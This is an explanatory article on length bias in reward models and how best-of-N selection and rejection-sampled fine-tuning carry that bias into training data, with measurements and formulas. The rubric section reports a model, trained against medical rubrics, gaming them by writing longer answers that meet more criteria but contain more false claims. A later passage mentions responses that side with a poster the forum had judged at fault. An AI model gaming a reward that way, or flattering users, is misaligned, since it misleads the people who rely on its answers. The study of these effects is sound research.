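# Length bias in reward models and its transfer into rejection-sampled fine-tuning data

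## Reward models, revisions and rejection-sampled fine-tuning

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use reward models, among other things, to filter training data. They have a model write several answers to the same question, score each one, and train on the one with the highest score. Many reward models give longer answers higher scores, sometimes because those answers are better and sometimes regardless of quality. *Length bias* is a change in score caused by a response's length when its quality stays the same. If the filter has this bias, the training data get longer, and the model trained on them may write longer answers too. A judge with the same bias can then score the extra length as an improvement.

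### Learning a score from pairs

The raw material of a reward model is a set of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds up from a simple assumption: each response has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

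P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people would choose A in 69 of 100 comparisons. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 of 100.

To build the scorer, engineers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response. They then adjust the weights to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole set of comparisons. In the example this loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B, and in the second case training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The loss contains no term for accuracy or clarity. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses will lower it, and length is one of the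 easiest features to learn. Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives this as the reason reward models can learn length as a stand-in for quality.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a training pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.0 on a cooking question and 1.2 on a tax question therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. This makes the correlation between length and score among several answers to one prompt (the within-prompt correlation) more informative about length than the correlation over answers to many prompts (the pooled correlation).

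### Keeping the best of N

Rejection-sampled fine-tuning puts the score to work. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, often the ones from an earlier round of training.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ. According to Lambert, successful runs have used 10 to 30 responses per prompt or more.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
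4. Keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, so that it learns to reproduce them.

Developers may then repeat the process from the new model. Steps 2 to 4 on their own are best-of-N sampling, which does not change the model's weights. A service can also run these steps when a user asks a question. Step 5 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It trains the model only on the selected answers, without the scores or the discarded answers, and the model learns all the traits of the selected answers together, including their length.

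Step 4 can keep either the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. Lambert compares the two rules on an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives five responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best five overall takes two responses from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. The overall rule compares scores across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does little to justify. It can also change the average length of the dataset by changing which prompts remain in it.

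Lambert also suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on one randomly picked response per prompt as a control. If the reward-selected run does no better, the scores or the candidates carried no useful signal. The same control can isolate the effect of reward selection on length, since randomly picked responses are on average as long as the candidates.

### Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 is a well-documented early case. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of more than a million comparisons, for which annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how clear the choice was. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time. Agreement was 80.7% where annotators had rated one response significantly better, and 54.7%,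 slightly above chance, where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. The candidates in a best-of-N batch all come from one model answering one prompt, so many of the choices are probably close, and a surface feature such as length can most easily affect the outcome when the choice is close.

The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until the fourth version they used only rejection sampling, which draws many responses per prompt from a fixed model and then trains on the highest-scoring ones. After that they also applied proximal policy optimization (PPO) to the rejection-sampled model. PPO draws one response per prompt and updates the model as it goes.

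Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced candidates. The smaller models trained on its selected outputs, so any bias in the selection could reach them too. Touvron and colleagues measured the potential gain from selection as the gap between the highest and the median score among N samples. The gap widened as N grew towards 100, because the maximum kept rising while the median stayed flat. A larger N therefore selects more strongly for whatever correlates with the score, including length.

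Repeated selection also made the third version, which the team trained only on samples from the second, worse than its predecessors at rhyming lines in poems. From then on, the team mixed in the top samples from all earlier versions. They say this solved the problem but give no figures.

### Drafts, critiques and revisions

Selection can only choose among answers the model has already written. Another way to improve the data is to have the model rewrite its own answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic started with prompts that people had written to draw out harmful replies. They had the model draft a reply, then instructed it to point out what was harmful in the draft, and then to rewrite the draft accordingly. In their example, the model first names an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then notes that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and advises against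 it in the revision.

A revision has the same form as a draft, so the cycle can run again. The researchers ran it four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. They had no step for rejecting bad revisions. When they later scored the revisions with reward models trained on human comparisons, the harmlessness score rose with every revision and the helpfulness score fell, so whether a revision counts as an improvement can depend on which reward model is used.

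Adding a filter makes this process similar to rejection sampling. A draft is critiqued, revised and scored, and the revision enters the dataset only if it scores well enough. The filter varies between papers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the model produced N revisions from one piece of written feedback, and the revision that best incorporated the feedback went into the training set. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each revision with the version before it. A single language model writes feedback, rewrites the answer and then judges the pair. A winning revision becomes the new draft, for at most ten rounds. The loop stops early if a revision loses, and the last accepted answer becomes training data.

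Length differences are harder to attribute to selection when the candidates include revisions. Fresh samples all come from the same model under the same prompt, so if the kept samples are systematically longer than the rest, selection caused the difference. A revision follows an instruction to change a draft, and it may already be longer than that draft before it is scored.

### Scorers in current use

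Training reports from 2026 show that developers still use rejection sampling, with different scorers for different kinds of data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, describes several scorers. For chat, the team sampled multiple responses per prompt from GLM-5, another developer's model, and had a generative reward model pick the best. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its assessment as text, so it closely resembles a language-model judge. The team did not need such a judge for code that runs on graphics chips. They discarded programs that failed to compile or returned wrong numbers, and kept the fastest of the rest. NVIDIA's later report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), largely keeps the chat recipe and adds newer responses from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models.

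Other teams use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer each question, a grader adds up the weights of the criteria each answer meets, and the highest-scoring answer goes into the training set if it is above a threshold. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, Tencent's researchers drew four reasoning traces per question and selected examples using a check of the final answer, a language-model critic and a preference for questions on which the traces agreed. They kept about a million examples, trained on them starting again from the pretrained checkpoint, and went through this cycle only once.

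Some types of scorer favour length more than others. A test of whether code compiles does not directly favour long programs, but a rubric might favour long answers because they have more chances to include the required content. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that check whether an answer contains particular content carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, and meeting them was associated with length.

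Developers also set length on purpose. The Nemotron 3.5 team removed reasoning responses *shorter* than 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) to concentrate on developed, multi-step reasoning. That filter explains why this part of the data is long, even without a biased reward model. For chat, by contrast, *GLM-5* (2026) describes a response style tuned to be more concise than that of GLM-4.5. Its developers used rejection sampling mainly for material such as logic problems with checkable answers. Length bias in the strict sense is therefore mostly a concern for chat and other open-ended writing, where a learned model still determines which responses are kept.

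### Three claims about length

Length bias means that length itself raises the score a reward model gives a response. This is easy to confuse with the claims that longer responses score higher or that they are better.

Researchers have repeatedly reported since 2020 that longer responses score higher. This correlation is easy to compute from a set of scored responses, but it doesn't explain why the scores are higher. Length may partly reflect real differences in quality.

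Longer responses are sometimes better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge written work, the researchers generated outputs at different levels of quality and had people compare them. The output designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a scorer that only counted words would have looked almost perfect on that set. The researchers then regenerated outputs to reverse which was longer, but they caution that this doesn't isolate length, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may change the quality.

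Showing that length itself raises the score requires changing a response's length and nothing else. This is difficult because the usual method is to have a language model rewrite the response, and the model tends to fix other things too. *RATE* (2024) illustrates the problem with a different attribute, whether a text begins with a vowel. The original text began with a vowel, contained typos and scored −7.6. The rewrite began with a consonant and scored −5.6, which looks like an effect of the first letter. But when the researchers had the rewrite changed back to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6, so the whole difference came from the corrected typos. *RATE* therefore compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, since both have had the same incidental corrections. Applying this method to length, it concludes that apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.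 This need not hold for every reward model, but a correlation between length and score does not by itself show that length raises the score.

Suppose a reward model scores a 120-word answer above a 60-word answer that leaves out a necessary step. The missing step can explain the difference without any length bias. But if padding the 120-word answer to 200 words by repeating its points raises its score from 1.0 to 1.4, that increase is length bias. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model now predicts that people would choose the padded version over the original about 60% of the time. This prediction might even be right, if annotators also favor longer answers. The model would then predict preference accurately but measure quality with a length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore aims for no length-driven difference in reward between equally correct answers, which still allows a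 longer answer to score higher if it is more correct.

Either length bias or a real advantage of longer answers could make the responses kept in a filtered dataset longer than the candidates. The average length alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Length bias can look like progress only if several things happen in turn. Scores must rise with length among answers to the same prompt, selection must favour the longer candidates, and fine-tuning must make the model's own answers longer. Revision may lengthen the selected answers further before fine-tuning. Finally, a judge comparing the new model with a baseline must reward the extra length. An experiment in *C2* (2026) included every step except revision. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the picks, and tested the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language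 model judges answers against a baseline's. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This correction lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point, from 42.1% to 41.3% with the researchers' own reward model and from 39.9% to 39.3% with a rival one.

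## How far reward model scores follow length

Reward models examined in 2023 gave clearly higher scores to longer answers. The leading models in a 2026 comparison favored longer answers only weakly when ranking answers to the same prompt, and they often gave a correct answer a lower score after it was padded. Reward models have changed, but the result also depends on the measure. The same model's scores can correlate positively with length on one measure and negatively on another.

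### Pooled, within-prompt and controlled measures

Researchers can compute a pooled correlation between length and score from any set of scored responses, regardless of which prompt each response answers. A within-prompt correlation requires several responses to each prompt. To compute it, researchers either calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results, or subtract each prompt's mean length and mean score from the length and score of each of its responses and correlate the differences.

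Neither correlation can separate length from quality. To try to isolate length, one can take a longer and a shorter version of the same content and subtract the shorter one's score from the longer one's, r(x, y_long) − r(x, y_short), but a rewrite rarely changes only length.

The pooled and within-prompt correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of three prompts:

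| Prompt | Shortest answer | Middle answer | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Peru | 20 words, score 1.0 | 40 words, score 0.8 | 60 words, score 0.6 |
| Explain how to poach an egg | 120 words, score 2.0 | 140 words, score 1.8 | 160 words, score 1.6 |
| Compare two pension plans | 220 words, score 3.0 | 240 words, score 2.8 | 260 words, score 2.6 |

Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is −1, so the shortest answer has the highest score. The pooled correlation is +0.92 because the prompts that call for longer answers happen to have higher scores throughout. Best-of-N sampling with N = 3 keeps the shortest answer for each prompt. The kept answers average 120 words, 20 fewer than the candidates, although the pooled correlation would suggest a strong preference for length.

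The pooled figure is also partly arbitrary, since training doesn't fix the overall level of each prompt's scores. Subtracting 1 from every score for the egg question and 2 from every score for the pension question doesn't change which responses win or the within-prompt correlation of −1, but it lowers the pooled correlation from +0.92 to −0.20.

Best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so whether it favours long answers depends on how score relates to length within each prompt. A filter that keeps the highest scores overall also compares answers across prompts. In the example, it would keep the three pension answers, which average 240 words.

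*One Bias After Another* makes the same argument about best-of-N and shows how much the pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ on real data. Five reward models scored 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Ignoring sign, the pooled correlations averaged 0.316 and the within-prompt correlations about 0.10. A published correction that targets the pooled correlation reduced its average to 0.037, but the within-prompt average was then 0.116, no lower than before.

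### Measurements from 2023

Early evidence comes from *Loose lips sink ships*, in which Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned chat model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, a collection of human choices between two replies in a dialogue. They plotted score against the logarithm of length and found what they call a strong correlation, with longer outputs tending to score higher. The plot pools all the outputs, so it doesn't show how the model would rank several answers to one prompt.

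Shen and colleagues also proposed that length becomes a shortcut for predicting annotators' choices, either because annotators may prefer longer replies or because length may go along with other qualities they like. They point out that if the held-out comparisons come from the same annotators, the shortcut works on them too, and a model that relies on it can look accurate in ordinary testing. The weakness then appears only on answers of a different kind, such as those of a language model in training.

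In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the correlation between length and reward model score among responses to the same prompt. They trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, with upvotes deciding which answer is preferred. RLCD contains dialogue replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, one of them asking for unhelpful output, so its labels involve no human choice. For each reward model, the researchers computed the correlation within sets of eight responses, then averaged across sets.

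| Training data | Longer answer preferred | Reward model accuracy | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

These correlations are high, and differences between prompts cannot explain them because each set of eight shares a prompt. They also seem higher than the length preference in the training data would suggest. In WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model trained on their choices has the highest correlation of the three.

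### How a slight preference becomes a strong correlation

Part of the explanation is that scores can correlate strongly with length even when length changes them only slightly. A reward model might learn nothing from WebGPT except that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. To match that rate under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would need to score the longer answer only about 0.23 higher. If it did this by adding a fixed bonus per word, the within-prompt correlation between score and length would be exactly 1, however small the bonus. The correlation would be lower only if other features also affected the score.

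A correlation of 0.72 therefore means that length accounts for roughly half of the variation in score among answers to the same prompt (0.72 squared is 0.52), and everything else the model learned accounts for the rest. On WebGPT, the model had learned little besides length, since its accuracy of 61.5% is less than six points above that of always choosing the longer answer. This may also be why WebGPT produced the strongest correlation despite having the weakest length imbalance.

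Singhal and colleagues also looked at which training pairs the models had learned from. They defined a model's confidence on a pair as the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, averaged over all passes through the data after the first. Most pairs had a confidence near zero, meaning the model had hardly learned to separate the two answers. They then grouped the pairs by confidence and counted how often the preferred answer in each group was the longer one.

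The share of pairs in which the longer answer had won rose steadily with the model's confidence in the correct answer. The longer answer had usually won the pairs that the model judged correctly with high confidence. In the pairs it got confidently wrong, the model had scored the longer answer higher, but the shorter one had usually won. The researchers conclude that a fairly small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may have a disproportionate effect on training.

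The loss function suggests why this would happen. At the start of training, the two scores in a pair are about equal, so every pair affects the weights by a similar amount. Many of these updates point in unrelated directions, because what makes an answer about tax law good has little to do with what makes an answer about volcanoes good. But length is the same feature in every pair. If longer answers win even slightly more often, the updates favor length on average, and the model can learn this preference early.

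Easy pairs explain only part of the correlation. When the researchers trained new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Balancing the data so that longer answers won half the time removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it was still 0.62. Perhaps the RLCD replies written under the better instruction contained more content, so a model that rewards content would still tend to favour long replies.

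*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison with human preferences than a correlation between length and score does. The researchers trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. People had preferred the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs. The Qwen-based model agreed with them on 80.7% of those pairs, but on only 56.9% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter reply. The figures for the Gemma-based model were 80.9% and 47.6%, so it did worse than chance on pairs where people had preferred the shorter reply.

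By these figures, the Qwen-based model chose the longer reply in about 65% of all pairs and the Gemma-based model in about 69%, compared with 58% for people. The comparison with people understates how much the models exaggerate the preference for longer replies. If a reward model with about 70% accuracy made errors that were unrelated to length, those errors would pull its rate towards one half, and it would choose the longer reply only about 53% of the time.

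### The bias flattens out

Zhao and colleagues also examined the shape of the relation between length and score. Most earlier corrections assumed a straight line, with each extra word adding the same amount to the score. The researchers instead trained a small network to predict the reward model's score for a reply from only the reply's length in tokens. The network could learn any smooth curve, so its predictions showed the shape of the relation.

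The predicted score rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then was much flatter and in some cases declined slightly. An 80-token reply could therefore score clearly higher than a 40-token one, while a 240-token reply would score little or no higher than a 200-token one.

This pooled curve reflects quality as well as length. In a dialogue dataset, a ten-word reply may often be an evasion or a fragment, which a reward model should score below an 80-word reply, so some of the steep part of the curve may reflect real differences in quality. The bend at 100 tokens probably doesn't apply to all datasets. The replies in the plot run to only about 300 tokens. Answers in the Stack data averaged 236 tokens, well past the bend, and Singhal and colleagues still found a within-prompt correlation of 0.55 there. The bend may depend on which lengths are common in the training comparisons.

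Given this curve, a single coefficient can mislead someone filtering data, because the same reward model could favour length strongly among candidates of 30 to 90 tokens and hardly at all among candidates of 200 to 300.

### Newer reward models mark long answers down

*One Bias After Another* reports a controlled test of five reward models. Four of them were at or near the top of a public leaderboard. Three of these are from Skywork's second series and share a training procedure, though each starts from a different language model. The fourth is from AllenAI. The fifth model is older and much weaker. OpenAssistant released it in 2023 and built it on the language model DeBERTa.

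The researchers used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset because the length of a solution doesn't affect whether it is correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length or more, with fuller explanation and added context but the same answer. These verbose solutions averaged 477 words.

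For each problem, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the concise correct solution above the incorrect one, then repeated the check with the verbose correct solution. A model that scores solutions only on correctness should do equally well both times. The table shows these results and three sets of correlations from the same paper.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
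|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The DeBERTa model fits the simple account, in which scores follow length. When the solutions were of ordinary length, it picked the correct one half the time, no better than chance. When the correct solution was verbose, it picked it 83.7% of the time. Since it could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length, it would presumably have picked a verbose incorrect one about as often.

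All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, with drops ranging from 7.5 percentage points for Skywork's Llama-based model to 25 for AllenAI's. AllenAI's model ranked the wrong solution higher for about 19% of the problems when the correct one was concise, and for about 44% when it was verbose. For at least a quarter of the problems, the longer wording of the correct solution was enough to make the model prefer a wrong answer. The paper suggests that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for verbosity, but it did not test this by training the same model with and without the curation.

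It is unclear how much of the drop comes from length. The rewriting prompt asked for additional explanation and context, so the verbose solution differs in content as well as length. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote it may also have written it clumsily. Many people would also prefer a clear 171-word solution to a 477-word one for a grade-school problem. The test did not include verbose *wrong* solutions, which would have shown whether the newer models penalise verbosity in general. Reward models do differ a great deal, since all five scored the same texts and one model's scores moved in the opposite direction from the rest.

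At first sight the correlations on RewardBench 2 contradict this result. RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models with prompts on safety, reasoning and chat. Longer responses on it tended to receive higher scores from all five models, including the four that marked verbose maths solutions down. (These are rank correlations, which compare the order of lengths with the order of scores.)

These figures are pooled across prompts, which mostly resolves the contradiction. As in the egg and pension plan example, prompts that call for long responses may get higher scores overall, even if the reward model ignores or penalises length among answers to the same prompt. The benchmark's responses also differ in quality, and the better ones may be longer. The maths test made an extreme change, nearly tripling the length of a solution that was already complete. A reward model could score a full answer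 above a thin one and still give a padded answer a lower score.

The AlpacaEval results support the first of these explanations, at least in part, because the pooled and within-prompt correlations there come from the same responses, and the pooled ones were about three times as large. AllenAI's model has a pooled correlation of 0.369 on RewardBench 2 but a slightly negative within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval.

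The last column of the table matters most for filtering maths data. It covers the five models' scores for 64 solutions per problem from a small Llama model that was not told to pad its answers. For the four newer models, the within-prompt correlation between score and length is practically zero. The clear penalty on rewritten solutions almost disappears for the ordinary solutions that a best-of-N filter would see.

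Within-prompt correlations are around 0.1 in these figures, compared with around 0.6 in those from 2023. Some of that fall is probably real, but the figures are not directly comparable, because Singhal and colleagues trained each of their reward models on a single dataset, and the prompts and candidates were different. A strong dependence on length was also not universal in 2023, as OpenAssistant's model from that year has within-prompt correlations of only 0.168 and 0.297.

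### Rubrics reward coverage

Whether scoring with a rubric protects against length bias depends on what the criteria require, even though none of them explicitly requires a long answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria for 500 medical and science prompts. Criteria that check for the presence of content accounted for 90.2%. Most of these require a particular fact, for example that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Others require a list of at least three symptoms, a safety disclaimer or a certain style. Criteria that check for the absence of something, such as false statements or invented details, accounted for 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, the imbalance is milder, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

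With such weights, writing more raises the expected score. If one more sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 5% chance of breaking a prohibition worth 4, it gains 1 point on average and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and explains that rubrics end up this way because people can list what a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can go wrong.

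Mahmoud and colleagues found that, in a model they were training against medical rubrics, satisfaction of the presence criteria correlated with length at 0.525 within prompts. For the absence criteria the correlation was −0.005, indistinguishable from zero. The first figure is nearly as high as Singhal and colleagues' figure for Stack, but the two are not directly comparable, because Mahmoud and colleagues took the responses to each prompt from eight successive stages of training. Over those stages the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and satisfaction of the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither causes the other, and the researchers call their evidence correlational. A within-prompt correlation over samples from one fixed model would be more relevant to rejection sampling, and it could be lower.

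The same study contains a real example of pooling hiding a relation. Across all prompts and stages, responses that satisfied more of the rubric seemed to contain no more false claims, or even fewer. This happened because responses to hard prompts satisfied less of the rubric and contained more errors. After the researchers subtracted each prompt's averages, they found that responses to the same prompt contained more false claims as they came to satisfy more of the rubric.

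In the study, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the trained model's responses against the original model's. Using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's much shorter responses on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

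So the preference for the long responses came from the rubric, not the judges. This doesn't show that language-model judges are free of length bias in general, because the judges in the comparison without a rubric had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. A judge with a less careful prompt might have decided differently.

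### Judges and the case for fuller answers

Many studies have found that language-model judges prefer longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They hypothesize that the quality of an answer is proportional to the sum of its *desirability* and its *information mass*. Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable, which depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length. They measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text can't be predicted from the question.

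To test it, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions in several styles and judge each version against its ordinary answers. A win rate of 50% would mean that the judge favored neither. One version repeated the ordinary answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. But when the prompt asked for a detailed answer that covered every relevant aspect, the result beat the ordinary answer, which in turn beat a concise one. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16%.

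The repeated answers are about as pure a test of length as one can get, and on them the judge penalised length, whereas a judge that simply counted words would have rewarded it. This judge rewarded more information, which longer answers usually contain.

The proposed formula, which treats quality as a sum, is less convincing than the experiments. It implies that an answer could make up for being toxic or illogical by being informative enough. Hu and colleagues themselves say that information helps when nothing else is wrong with the answer, which is closer to a threshold than to a sum. Their judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and current judges may weigh information differently.

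Readers do not always want more information. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a certain tweet is offensive. The GPT-4 judge chose an answer that discussed the question for more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. A judge can therefore respond to real content and still be biased in a practical sense, if it values extra content more than people do.

Zhao and colleagues set out to remove the effect of length from reward scores, but they concede that human preferences may depend on length. They note that, for summaries and answers to open questions, people tend to rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a short, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for a long answer. Such cases may make up most of the 58% of Anthropic's comparisons in which people chose the longer reply. If so, a reward model whose scores had no correlation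 with length would not match those people's preferences.

*Reward Bias Substitution* uses a stricter definition, under which a feature is spurious if the expected true quality of an answer does not depend on it once we know the prompt and all the other features under study. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which other features we measure. If we measure only politeness and formatting, length is not spurious because it still correlates with completeness, but it may be spurious if we also measure completeness directly.

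The same paper gives an example in which more honest answers are longer on average. The researchers collected 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side anyway were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Disagreeing with someone tends to require more explanation. A reward model that rightly preferred the responses that disagreed would therefore also appear to prefer long ones on any measure of correlation between score and length.

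## How keeping the top-scored response changes dataset length

A correlation between length and score changes a dataset only when someone filters the responses by score. The length shift is the mean length of the kept responses minus the mean length of all the candidates. Its size depends on how strongly score correlates with length among responses to the same prompt, how much those responses vary in length, and how many candidates are sampled for each one kept.

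### An exact formula

Give each candidate a selection weight w, proportional to its chance of entering the dataset, and let L be its length. Then

length shift = Cov(w, L) / E[w],

where the covariance and the mean run over all candidates. Suppose four answers to a prompt are 100, 150, 250 and 300 tokens long, and the filter keeps the 250-token one. That answer has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so E[w] is 0.25. The mean of w × L is 62.5 and the product of the two means is 0.25 × 200 = 50, which leaves a covariance of 12.5. Dividing by 0.25 gives 50 tokens, the difference between the kept answer and the average of 200.

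The formula is the selection term of the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price derived to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In biology, w is fitness. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Price's remark that the mathematics applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". The full equation has another term for changes in the trait between parent and offspring. This term is zero in best-of-N sampling because the chosen response is copied unchanged, but it would not be zero if a model revised the response after selection.

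Frank accepts some biologists' criticism that the Price equation is a tautology, in the sense that it expresses the total change in another form, but he argues that such equivalences are useful when they reveal hidden relations. When applied to a data filter, the equation holds for any scorer and any distribution of lengths, but it can't be used to predict a shift in length without knowing the covariance.

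For best-of-N, the weight follows from the scores. Let F be the distribution function of the scores for one prompt, as in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), so that F(r) is the share of the model's possible answers that score r or less. An answer with score r wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability F(r)^(N−1) if ties are negligible. Any of the N samples could be that answer, so

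w = N · F(r)^(N−1).

This weight averages 1 for every prompt, and the length shift is simply Cov(w, L).

When the top-scored of N = 16 responses is kept, a response with the median score has a weight of 0.0005 relative to its frequency in the model's ordinary output. The weight reaches 1 at about the 83rd percentile of score, 3.3 at the 90th, and 13.8 at the 99th. Half of the kept responses come from the top 4% of the model's output by score, or the top 1% with N = 64.

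An answer's weight depends only on its rank, so doubling every score doesn't change the weights, and even a tiny length bonus decides between answers that are otherwise tied.

### The normal approximation

Statisticians call the length that belongs to the highest score a *concomitant* of the maximum. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) defines the term for any paired measurements: sort the pairs by one variable, and the partner of its largest value is the concomitant of that value. If score and length follow a joint normal distribution, the expected concomitant has a simple formula, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits to the statisticians David and Galambos. Applied to best-of-N, it gives

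length shift ≈ ρ · σ_L · m_N.

Here ρ is the within-prompt correlation between length and score, σ_L is the standard deviation of length among answers to one prompt, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

The highest of N scores lies on average m_N standard deviations above the mean score. An answer whose score is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected length ρ · z standard deviations above the mean length. Setting z to m_N gives the formula.

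m_N is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.42 for N = 8, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64. For other sample sizes, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, which is 2.82 for N = 256. Because m_N grows slowly, sampling 64 answers instead of 16 increases the length shift by only about a third.

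Suppose the answers to a typical prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60. If ρ is 0.4 and N is 16, the shift is 0.4 × 60 × 1.77, or about 42 tokens, so the kept answers average 242. If longer answers tend to score lower and ρ is −0.2, the kept answers average about 21 tokens shorter than the candidates. The table gives the shift in tokens for other cases with the same standard deviation.

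| Within-prompt correlation | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +43 | +60 | +74 | +98 |
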